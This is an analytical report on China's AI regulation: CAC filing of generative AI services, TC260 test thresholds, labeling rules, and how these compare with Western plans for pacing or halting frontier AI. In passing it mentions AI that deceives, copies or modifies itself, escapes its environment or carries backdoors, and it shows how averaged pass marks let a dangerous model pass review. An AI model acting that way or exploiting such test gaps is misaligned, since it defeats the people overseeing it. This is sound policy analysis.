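# China's AI safety institute, risk frameworks, registration and labeling rules, 2023–2026

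## How China makes AI rules, and what Western plans ask governments to do

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through a growing body of rules, technical standards and policy documents, most of them from 2023 or later. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must complete a filing with the internet regulator, and it must label its models' text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. A national standards committee published versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and recommended responses, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Those institutes are government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI models for serious risks.

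Over roughly the same years, Western researchers, campaigners and company executives published proposals for what governments and developers should do as AI approaches and passes human ability. These transition plans differ widely, including on whether development should continue at all, but several of their requests sound like things China already does. These include having governments register or license models, test them before release, and assign a public body to watch for danger.

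The resemblance matters because many of the plans eventually need China's cooperation. If Beijing has independently adopted the measures that Western safety advocates want, an agreement can build on them, but negotiators who rely on the resemblance will be surprised if only the names match. Telling which is the case requires some knowledge of Chinese administrative law, which determines how binding each document is, and a close reading of what the plans request.

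### The regulators

Four bodies come up repeatedly, and the most important is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It regulates the internet and data and leads on most of the country's binding AI rules. Unusually by Western standards, the same organization is also, under a second name, the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The CAC therefore has more political weight than its place on a government chart would suggest. It built its authority by controlling online content, which is still a large part of its work.

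The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecoms companies and oversees electronics, software and manufacturing. It both promotes and regulates the AI industry. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and reviews large investment projects, so it influences AI developers mainly through money, electricity and permission to build.

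The fourth body, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), is a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. Its experts come from companies, universities and state laboratories. It has no power to make binding rules, and its drafts become national standards only when the state's standards authorities issue them. It still belongs on this list with the ministries because it publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework and writes most of the technical detail on which the CAC relies.

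On paper, China's Legislation Law sets fairly clear limits on the rules each agency can make. A ministry, or an agency with equivalent powers such as the CAC, may make rules only within its own remit and only to carry out a law or a decision of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Without that backing, it cannot add to the duties of citizens and companies. Rules from different ministries rank equally, so neither the CAC nor MIIT can overrule the other, and the State Council settles conflicts. When a subject falls within several remits, the agencies usually sign the rules together. Seven agencies, including the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT, signed the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services.

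Ministries face two further limits. Where no higher law covers an offence, a ministry's rule can normally impose a fine of no more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large technology company. The Administrative Licensing Law also bars ministries from creating new licences by rule. This helps explain why the CAC calls its process for generative AI services a "filing" rather than a licence, even though a company must complete it before it can lawfully open its service to the public.

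### Eight kinds of document, from statute to speech

Chinese documents about AI range from statutes that courts enforce to speeches that are not legally binding, but foreign coverage often describes any of them as "new rules".

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; can create licences and heavy penalties | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 |
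| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds everyone, within the limits of the laws | Network data security regulations, in force since 2025 |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and the CAC, alone or jointly | Binds companies within the agency's remit; small fines unless a law allows more | Interim Measures for generative AI services, 2023 |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or the standards authorities with its approval | Companies must comply; they may not sell products or services that fall short | Labeling method for AI-generated content, 2025 |
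| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule or a regulator relies on it | Basic security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 |
| Technical guide | TC260 | None of its own | TC260's 2024 forerunner of those security requirements |
| Framework | TC260 | None; shows where standards and rules may go next | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Leader's speech | Party and state leaders | None; sets political direction | Xi Jinping on loss of control, July 2026 |

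China has no general AI law. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law is short and gives little detail, so most of the specific duties on AI companies come from rules and the standards attached to them (the middle of the table).

This order ranks documents by formal force, but in practice a document can carry more or less weight than its rank suggests. A voluntary document becomes binding in practice when officials with approval power start to rely on it. For example, TC260 writes a guide that recommends certain tests, and the CAC reviewers who decide whether a chatbot may launch then expect applicants to show the results. Companies then have little choice but to run the tests, although no law mentions the guide. After a year or two, the standards authorities may reissue the text as a recommended standard (GB/T), which is still voluntary in name. It is therefore safer to treat a GB/T standard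 as potentially binding until one has checked who relies on it.

Enforcement of binding rules can also be uneven. Chinese regulators tend to enforce in campaigns, with a burst of inspections and takedowns on one theme followed by a long quiet period, when nobody may be checking whether companies comply. Provincial and city governments handle much of the daily work, and they often have their own reasons to protect a leading local AI company.

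Speeches, in the bottom row, also need some care because Western readers see them most often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, collected such statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The most senior speaker is Xi, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The memo also cites China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

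Speeches do not legally bind companies. But Chinese officials are guided by the top leader's words when they draft plans and standards, so a statement from Xi can have effects that a similar statement from a Western head of government would not. The memo is a fair guide to what Chinese leaders are willing to say in public. However, advocates of a deal with China chose what to include, and the memo does not show how much of this language has reached the rules in the table that companies must obey.

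### What the Western plans request

Western plans for AI have quite different aims, and four of them cover most of the range. One is by the head of an AI company who wants to keep building AI under supervision. Two are by nonprofits that want to prevent superintelligence. The fourth treats AI chiefly as a problem of rivalry between states.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for increasingly strict AI rules during 2026. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices had become too weak. It proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outside testers, either civil servants or private firms under government inspection, would examine every AI model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons,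 loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only over those four risks and with safeguards against political favoritism.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as the other side's compliance can be verified. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had turned this plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier.

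The November proposal would cover more of companies' internal work than the June version. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or puts one to use internally. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The government's power to block models would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei still rejects a halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He supports both safety talks with China and tight controls on chip exports to it.

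ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, takes the opposite view on whether to continue. Its main plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. First, national laws and institutions would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from breaking that arrangement. Once both are in place, scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

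A shorter brief for governments, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, turns the first phase into administrative machinery. National AI safety institutes would become independent regulators and issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. FLOP here counts the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. The applicant must present a risk plan that includes procedures for shutting the system down.
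- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Holders must track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An application licence for developers who build on a model that already has a licence. Approval is automatic if the new product adds no significant capability.

The first two numbers are a total amount of computation and a computing speed. A data centre exactly at the compute threshold would need 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, a little over three years at full capacity, to reach the training threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover facilities far too small to train a frontier model in any useful time, presumably so that nobody could assemble a large run from many small sites. ControlAI also wants to ban certain capabilities outright, whatever the model's size, such as improving other AI or escaping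 its designated environment. A regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and seek criminal charges.

MIRI's researchers consider even this too weak. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, so no regulator could certify one as safe. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips, keep any cluster larger than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) inside monitored facilities, and restrict research on better training methods.

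The ban on research is based on an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a compute limit that works today would become inadequate within a few years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

Both nonprofits fear superintelligence, but ControlAI would start requiring training licences at ten times the amount of compute at which MIRI's ban begins. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its developer would not have needed a training licence under ControlAI's plan, but the run would have been illegal under MIRI's agreement.

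The remaining plan comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, and rests on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. Its licences cover the export of AI chips, not AI models. Deterrence means that a state making a reckless bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The plan also raises the possibility of making export control enforcement the US AI Safety Institute's main task. That role would be aimed partly at China, so it would be an awkward model for a Chinese safety institute.

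The table compares the plans. ControlAI's entry combines the brief with the three phases of *A Narrow Path*, and Amodei's combines the three essays.

| Request | ControlAI | Scher and colleagues | Amodei | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State testing body | Yes: safety institutes become independent regulators | No: a technical body verifies chips and training runs | Yes: an agency, or private testers under its supervision | No: the US institute might enforce export controls |
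| Company risk frameworks with thresholds | Risk plan as a condition of the training licence | None: the coalition sets the limits | Risk assessment for each new frontier model | Not among its three parts |
| Registration or licensing | Licences for training, compute and applications | Approval from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | No general licence among the five principles; power to block | For exports of chips, not for models |
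| Tests before release | Through the licence, which covers safety before, during and after development | None: control comes before training | Mandatory | Not among its three parts |
| Content labels | None in the brief or the three phases | None in the agreement as they describe it | None among the five principles | None among its three parts |
| International agreement | Yes, in the second phase | Yes, the core of the plan | Yes, as a third step, with export controls kept | Deterrence does this work |

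The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to support international work on slowing automated AI development. The group uses "pacing" to mean control over when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction, which could be one country or many.

The row on labels is the most uniform in the table because none of the four plans includes a duty to label AI-generated content. ControlAI has campaigned on deepfakes, but its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) list that campaign separately from the work on superintelligence that produced *A Narrow Path*. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same distinction in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in discussing whether US federal law should override state law. He groups content labels with deepfakes and child safety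 as ordinary regulatory questions, where some override might be acceptable, but wants no override for rules on frontier models.

The omission makes sense because the transition plans are meant to address the danger from models that can design a pathogen or resist being switched off. A label shows where a picture came from, but it doesn't make such a model safer. China's labeling rules may well be good policy, and they may resemble labeling laws elsewhere, but they don't meet what the transition plans ask for.

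### Four questions for judging a match

Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, each pass a law requiring companies to "register AI models". Norland's law covers any chatbot open to the public. Officials ask the chatbot a few hundred questions, mostly to check that it does not insult the government or contradict the official history, and then register it. Sudland's law covers any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and officials there want to know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid.

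Suppose a bank runs a small customer-service bot, and a laboratory uses an enormous model only for its own research. Norland registers only the bot, while Sudland registers only the research model. Both countries can truthfully say that they register AI models, but a treaty couldn't rely on Norland's register to find dangerous training runs, because the register would list customer-service bots and omit models like the laboratory's.

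Four questions bring out what went wrong:

1. Does the measure use the same words as the request in the plan?
2. Is it as binding as the plan requires?
3. Does the same event trigger it, and does it serve the same purpose?
4. Did the government adopt it for the reasons the plan gives?

Norland and Sudland agree on the first two and part ways on the other two.

Wording is the easiest thing to compare and the most likely to mislead, especially across languages. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in AI policy often use "safety" for harm that a system causes by itself and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. A translator has to choose one, and the choice can make a document seem closer to the Western debate than its writers intended. *Bei'an*, the word for the filing procedure, is translated as "filing", "record-filing"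 or "registration", and "registration" sounds much closer than "filing" to what the plans propose.

The table of Chinese instruments gives a first indication of how binding each rule is, but that has to be adjusted for how regulators act in practice. The rules should then be compared with ControlAI's plan, not with what Western governments currently do. ControlAI complains that AI companies' safety commitments are still voluntary and that national laws lack enforceable rules on extinction risk. Its plan calls for a regulator that may delete an AI system and prosecute the people who built it, so a Chinese rule can be stricter than anything in American law and still fall well short of the plan. ControlAI also specifies that the regulator be independent, which excludes an agency that doubles as a Party office, however strict it may be.

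The third question matters most. In these plans, a model's scale or capability usually triggers the control, which often applies before public release. Scher and colleagues give the most direct reason, which is that merely running a model capable of catastrophe is dangerous, so a check at public launch comes too late. According to Stanton, Amodei starts from a less drastic position but reaches a similar conclusion, with assessments when training begins and again when a company first uses a model internally. A rule that applies only when a service opens to the public would miss the systems that worry them most. Rules with the same trigger can still have different purposes, and the content of the tests is usually the surest sign of purpose.

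Motive is the hardest of the four to establish. The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, before any of these four plans appeared, so the plans cannot have inspired them. Chinese officials could still have come to the same worry independently. The best evidence of that would be drafting notes, official explanations and what inspectors look for. Speeches would be much weaker evidence.

A good safety test works whatever the reason for it, but a government's motive affects whether it extends its rules to new cases, such as a powerful model that a company never plans to release. Fear of losing control gives a government reason to cover that model, while a desire for orderly public speech does not. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues depends on governments having that fear. They judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence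 to stop, and they expect the political will to come only if leaders are persuaded of the danger. Xi warned about loss of control a year later. His warning would be stronger evidence of a change of mind if binding rules for unreleased models followed it.

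## Filing and registration of generative AI services

The filing system for generative AI is the Chinese measure that most resembles a licence for AI models. It is based on the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The signatories include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the national broadcasting regulator. The broadcasting regulator's involvement suggests that the rules are more about what the public reads and watches than about runaway models.

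### Which services have to file

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes companies that offer a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally indefinitely without filing under the Measures.

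The duty applies only to public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", or roughly, those that could shape what people think or help them to organize. The Measures do not define the phrase, which comes from older internet regulation, and officials seem to read it broadly. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a company that sells help with the procedure, lists translation tools, coding assistants, customer support and AI functions in cars among the services likely to need filing or registration. Few of these could mobilize people, but a company would be unwise to launch one without filing or registration on that basis.

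Article 17 creates the duty in a single sentence, which requires a security assessment and a filing under earlier rules on algorithms but sets no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision. The earlier rules give a provider ten working days after launch to file its algorithm, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. For generative AI, the CAC has built a more demanding procedure that comes before launch and examines the model itself. Companies often need to complete both, which the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

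### From self-assessment to a published number

Whether a company needs a filing or only a registration depends mostly on who controls the model. For example, a travel agency needs only a registration if it adds a chat window to its app and sends customers' questions to Alibaba's Qwen, which has already been through filing. If it instead downloads an open version of Qwen, trains it further on old bookings and runs it on its own servers, it needs a filing. Sabio treats changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as an especially important dividing line. An app that calls an overseas model with no Chinese filing ordinarily cannot use the registration route.

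A full filing goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer assesses its own service against the security requirements, or pays an outside agency to do it. Under the 2024 version of those requirements, an in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the CAC. The application describes the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and suppliers. It also includes working test accounts, so that officials can question the product themselves.
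3. The provincial office examines the application, may ask for changes, and passes it up to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a number.
5. The provider displays the model's name and number in the product. It must report changes to the filed information and reassess the model after important updates.

Sabio reports that Step 2 often causes delay because the product does not behave as the paperwork describes. No national rule sets a deadline for a decision. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, reports that review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for an application that deploys an existing one.

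Registration goes no further than the local office, which issues a "launch number" instead of a filing number. The application's provider is still responsible for its own content filters, privacy terms and complaints channel.

### The test behind the filing

Two documents set out what the assessment covers. The first is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical guide known as TC260-003. Its successor is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 as a recommended standard, but its introduction lists support for filing and registration among its purposes, and Sabio describes it as the current technical baseline for applicants. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside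 state laboratories and a police research institute.

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets
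- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
- two failings that matter in sensitive services such as medical advice: gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness

The developer then builds banks of test questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups and 20 or more for each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130, so the developer chooses how to distribute the rest. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, at least 500 that it should answer, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords. TC260 expected developers to update the keywords weekly and the main bank monthly.

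The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics acceptably rather than decline to discuss it.

These are the main numerical thresholds. "Clean" here means free of the listed risks.

| Check | Minimum sample | Threshold | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
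| Each source of training data | Random sample, no fixed size | Reject the source if over 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy | Main requirements |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | Reference appendix |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | Reference appendix |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% clean in each check | Main requirements; sample sizes in the appendix |
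| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

The figures barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 guide called for two software checks of the answers, one with keywords and one with a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories). The 2025 appendix combines them and applies the training-data samples separately to text, images, audio and video. The new standard adds checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior, and rules for models that run on phones or other devices.

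Under the 2025 appendix, missing one threshold makes the whole result for output safety non-compliant. For example, suppose people judge 930 of a chatbot's 1,000 sampled answers to be clean, and software passes 915 of another 1,000. Both results exceed the 90% threshold. The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, above the limit of 15, so its output safety result is non-compliant.

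The developer retrains the chatbot to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it fails again because it refuses only 282 of those it should refuse. After another round of training, the figures are 14 and 286, and the chatbot passes.

An application can still succeed if the service fails an item. Under TC260's 2024 guide, a company could explain why a different measure worked equally well or how it planned to fix the problem, and the service was then assessed overall as "partially" meeting the requirements. The CAC decides how much of this to accept in practice.

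The pass marks are averages, which make sense for judging the general tone of millions of conversations but are a poor way to detect a dangerous capability. If 20 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank asked for help making a deadly pathogen, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A chatbot that gave working instructions every time would lose about one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. The refusal test has the same weakness, because the model may wrongly answer up to 15 of the 300 questions. An official with a test account might still catch the problem.

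None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although an assessor could fit some questions about them under terrorism or national security. The 2024 guide told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks. The 2025 standard leaves this instruction out of its requirements and risk list.

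### How fast the registry has grown

The CAC had 64 generative AI services on file in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to a summary of its annual report in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). By the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registered applications (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 30 June 2026, the CAC had counted 988 filings and 598 registrations (TMTPost, *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026).

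By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration. These are the latest figures, published on 20 November in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Registrations have recently grown faster than filings. Local offices registered 46 applications in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 224 in September and October. This is probably because more companies now build on other companies' models and because companies fear enforcement, since the sharpest rise came after the CAC began a campaign against unfiled and unregistered services in April. The published totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

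Local government rewards also inflate the number of filings. Qian found dozens of cities that pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Local officials like to cite the number of filed models as evidence of innovation, and some of the 1,245 filings were probably made because of the rewards. The total is a reasonable guide to how many organizations have dealt with the regulator, but it doesn't reliably show how many advanced models China has.

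### What happens to services that do not file

Failure to file or register was among the first targets of the 2026 campaign. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That figure covers every kind of violation, including weak content filters and missing labels, and the CAC did not give a separate count for unfiled services.

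The campaign also extended to app stores. Huawei added a check on filings to its app store's review process. By September the phone app stores were rechecking apps they had already listed, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These checks may matter more than inspections, because a small developer might escape officials' notice but can't easily do without the app stores.

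Individual penalties look mild. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of enforcement cases from September, includes a Jiangsu company whose two websites passed users' questions to several companies' models without the required security assessment. The local CAC office warned the company, ordered it to correct the fault and had the people responsible disciplined. In Sichuan, officials took a WeChat mini-program offline because it lacked both an assessment and content labels. The CAC called the danger in both cases a "content security risk".

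This is in line with the Measures, which mostly borrow their penalties from other laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the company, criticize it publicly or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. For a service based abroad, the CAC can ask other agencies to block it. Yin and colleagues expect takedowns mainly where an unfiled service has many users or produces illegal content. They also mention a much harsher case, the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic output.

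### What the registry leaves out

The registry lists model families rather than individual versions. Qian found a single entry for DeepSeek, although its V3 and R1 models were very different products and R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, also released several models in 2025 that do not appear separately. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing.

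This would be a serious gap for a safety regulator, because new capabilities are most likely to appear in new versions. The standard requires developers to repeat the assessment in-house after an important update, but the company decides which updates are important and judges the results itself. Officials may later ask for the records, but the public list doesn't show whether they do.

Other systems never enter the registry. Qian lists companies' internal AI, non-public research such as military work, and services that Chinese companies run only overseas. The Measures contain no rule on publishing a model's weights openly. A developer that did this without offering a service to the mainland public could fairly argue that it had nothing to file.

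### How filing compares with the licences in the plans

Unlike ControlAI's training licence, the filing duty in the Chinese Measures has no threshold for compute or capability. A small poetry generator that an enthusiast trains and opens to the public may need a full filing, while the country's most powerful model needs none as long as its developer keeps it in-house. China is close to Norland, one of the imaginary countries described earlier.

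The timing also differs. As Qian notes, a company can submit a model for review only after finishing development. By then the developer has done the training that ControlAI wants to license, and its staff may have been using the model for months.

The one structural resemblance is that ControlAI's application licence, like registration, is a lighter route. But ControlAI's licence would depend on whether the application adds significant capability, while the Chinese route depends largely on whether the company has altered or independently deployed the model. An agent that calls a filed model, writes and runs its own code and works unsupervised for days could be far more capable than a plain chatbot, but may still qualify for the lighter route if the model's weights are unchanged. A florist that fine-tunes a tiny model to write greeting cards could need the heavier one.

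### Useful machinery or content control

A government that wants to control dangerous AI must know who is building it, have officials who can examine it, and be able to keep a product off the market. China can already do much of this. Yin and colleagues note that dual filing requires developers to disclose the core of their public systems, including risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, and tests of robustness and cybersecurity. Inspectors can also demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, and companies must give them technical help.

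Provincial offices have now taken hundreds of models through this process, and named managers are accountable for the results. Unlike most Western governments, Beijing could require every public chatbot to pass a biological weapons test without first having to find the companies or persuade them to give it access.

However, the evidence better supports the view that the system is mainly meant to control content. The legal trigger is influence over public opinion. Political content comes first in the list of risks, and the required keywords and refusal questions concentrate on politics and discrimination. Yin and colleagues add that the CAC tends to be more cautious about products that rely on foreign infrastructure, partly because these often lack "positive energy" mechanisms, the official term for steering content in an uplifting direction. The second phase of the 2026 campaign targeted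 false information, vulgarity, impersonation and harm to minors. Qian, who knows the records well, also concludes that the system exists to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability.

Many of the 31 risks, including privacy, discrimination and bad medical advice, would be familiar to a European or American regulator. These are ordinary consumer harms, and they are not what led people to write transition plans.

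Adapting the filing process to test whether models could help someone make biological weapons would also require different experts, a much stricter pass mark than 90%, and a new filing for each important version. Someone trained to spot an unacceptable answer about Chinese history cannot necessarily judge whether instructions for growing a virus would work. The CAC could probably make most of these changes for public chatbots by revising the standard, and the last revision took only 14 months. But a revision would not cover models that companies keep to themselves, because Article 2 excludes them from the Measures.

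## Labels on AI-generated content

A company must file its model before opening a service to the public and must then label what the model produces. The main rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration also signed. The agencies published them on 14 March 2025 with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which specifies what the labels must contain. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

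The rules distinguish two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that users can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. An implicit label identifies the content as AI-generated in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored inside the file). Viewers don't normally notice an implicit label, but software can read it.

### Origins in the deep synthesis rules

The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security signed China's first detailed rules on AI-made media in November 2022. They cover "deep synthesis", the official term for media that AI has made or altered, including swapped faces and cloned voices. Article 16 requires services to put a technical mark on their output. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the output might confuse or mislead the public, as with chatbots that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated faces and realistic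 virtual scenes. The 2023 Interim Measures extended the labeling duty to generative AI services.

The 2022 rules did not settle what a label should look like or who should act when one was missing. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, said the drafters of the new rules gave considerable attention to platforms' duties when content lacks a label.

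In an official Q&A, the CAC calls the labeling Measures a "normative document", which ranks below a departmental rule. Such a document cannot create penalties, so Article 13 refers violations to existing laws and rules. This makes little difference to companies because the duty to label already existed under the 2022 rules, and the standard that sets the details is mandatory.

### Who has to do what

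A service that generates content must add an explicit label when its output falls into one of the Article 17 categories, which now cover most chatbots and image generators. If users can download or export the output, the file must also contain this label. The service must also write an implicit label into the metadata and explain its labeling methods in its user agreement. When it files an algorithm or undergoes a security assessment, it must submit material on its labels.

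Platforms that distribute content, such as the video app Douyin, must check what users upload, attach a notice where necessary and give users a way to declare AI-made content. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labeling materials. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labeling tool.

Article 10 prohibits any person or organization from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools to do so. Selling a label remover probably breaks this rule. Files often lose metadata in ordinary use, and someone whose messaging app drops it while compressing a clip has probably not broken the rule, because the deletion was not malicious.

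Article 9 allows a service to supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for it, according to the English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A film studio, for example, may not want "AI-generated" printed across its footage. The user agreement must state the user's responsibilities, and the service must keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. The exception covers only the explicit label, so the metadata stays in the file. A studio that later publishes the footage must declare that it is AI-generated and add a visible label.

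### What the labels contain

Under the standard, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an explicit label that is written or spoken must refer both to AI and to generation or synthesis. Text can instead carry a small "AI" mark, and audio can use a rhythm.

| Medium | Form of explicit label | Placement | Minimum size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
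| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but it must be legible |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words at normal speed, or the rhythm short-long, short-short | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | None, but the rhythm must be clear |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; optional later | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |
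| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening screen; optional later | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat or other interactive screen | Words, shown continuously | Near the content, or at a suitable place on the screen | None, but it must be legible |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". In a video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the usual format for a phone held upright, the text must be at least 54 pixels high, or 5% of the width. The label can disappear after two seconds, however long the video is. The Measures also call for a notice around the player, which helps people who start watching halfway through but isn't included in downloaded copies.

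The implicit label is a metadata entry named "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, with seven fields:

- *Label* has the value 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if a platform suspects that it is.
- *ContentProducer* and *ProduceID* hold the name or code of the generating service and its unique number for the item.
- *ContentPropagator* and *PropagateID* hold the same information for the platform that distributes the item. Until there is one, they repeat the generating service's entries.
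- *ReservedCode1* and *ReservedCode2* are spaces where the service and the platform can store security information, such as a digital signature that would reveal tampering.

The standard doesn't require companies to use the last two fields. Without a signature, anyone with a metadata editor could change the producer's name or delete the whole entry, and a platform would have no simple way to detect the change.

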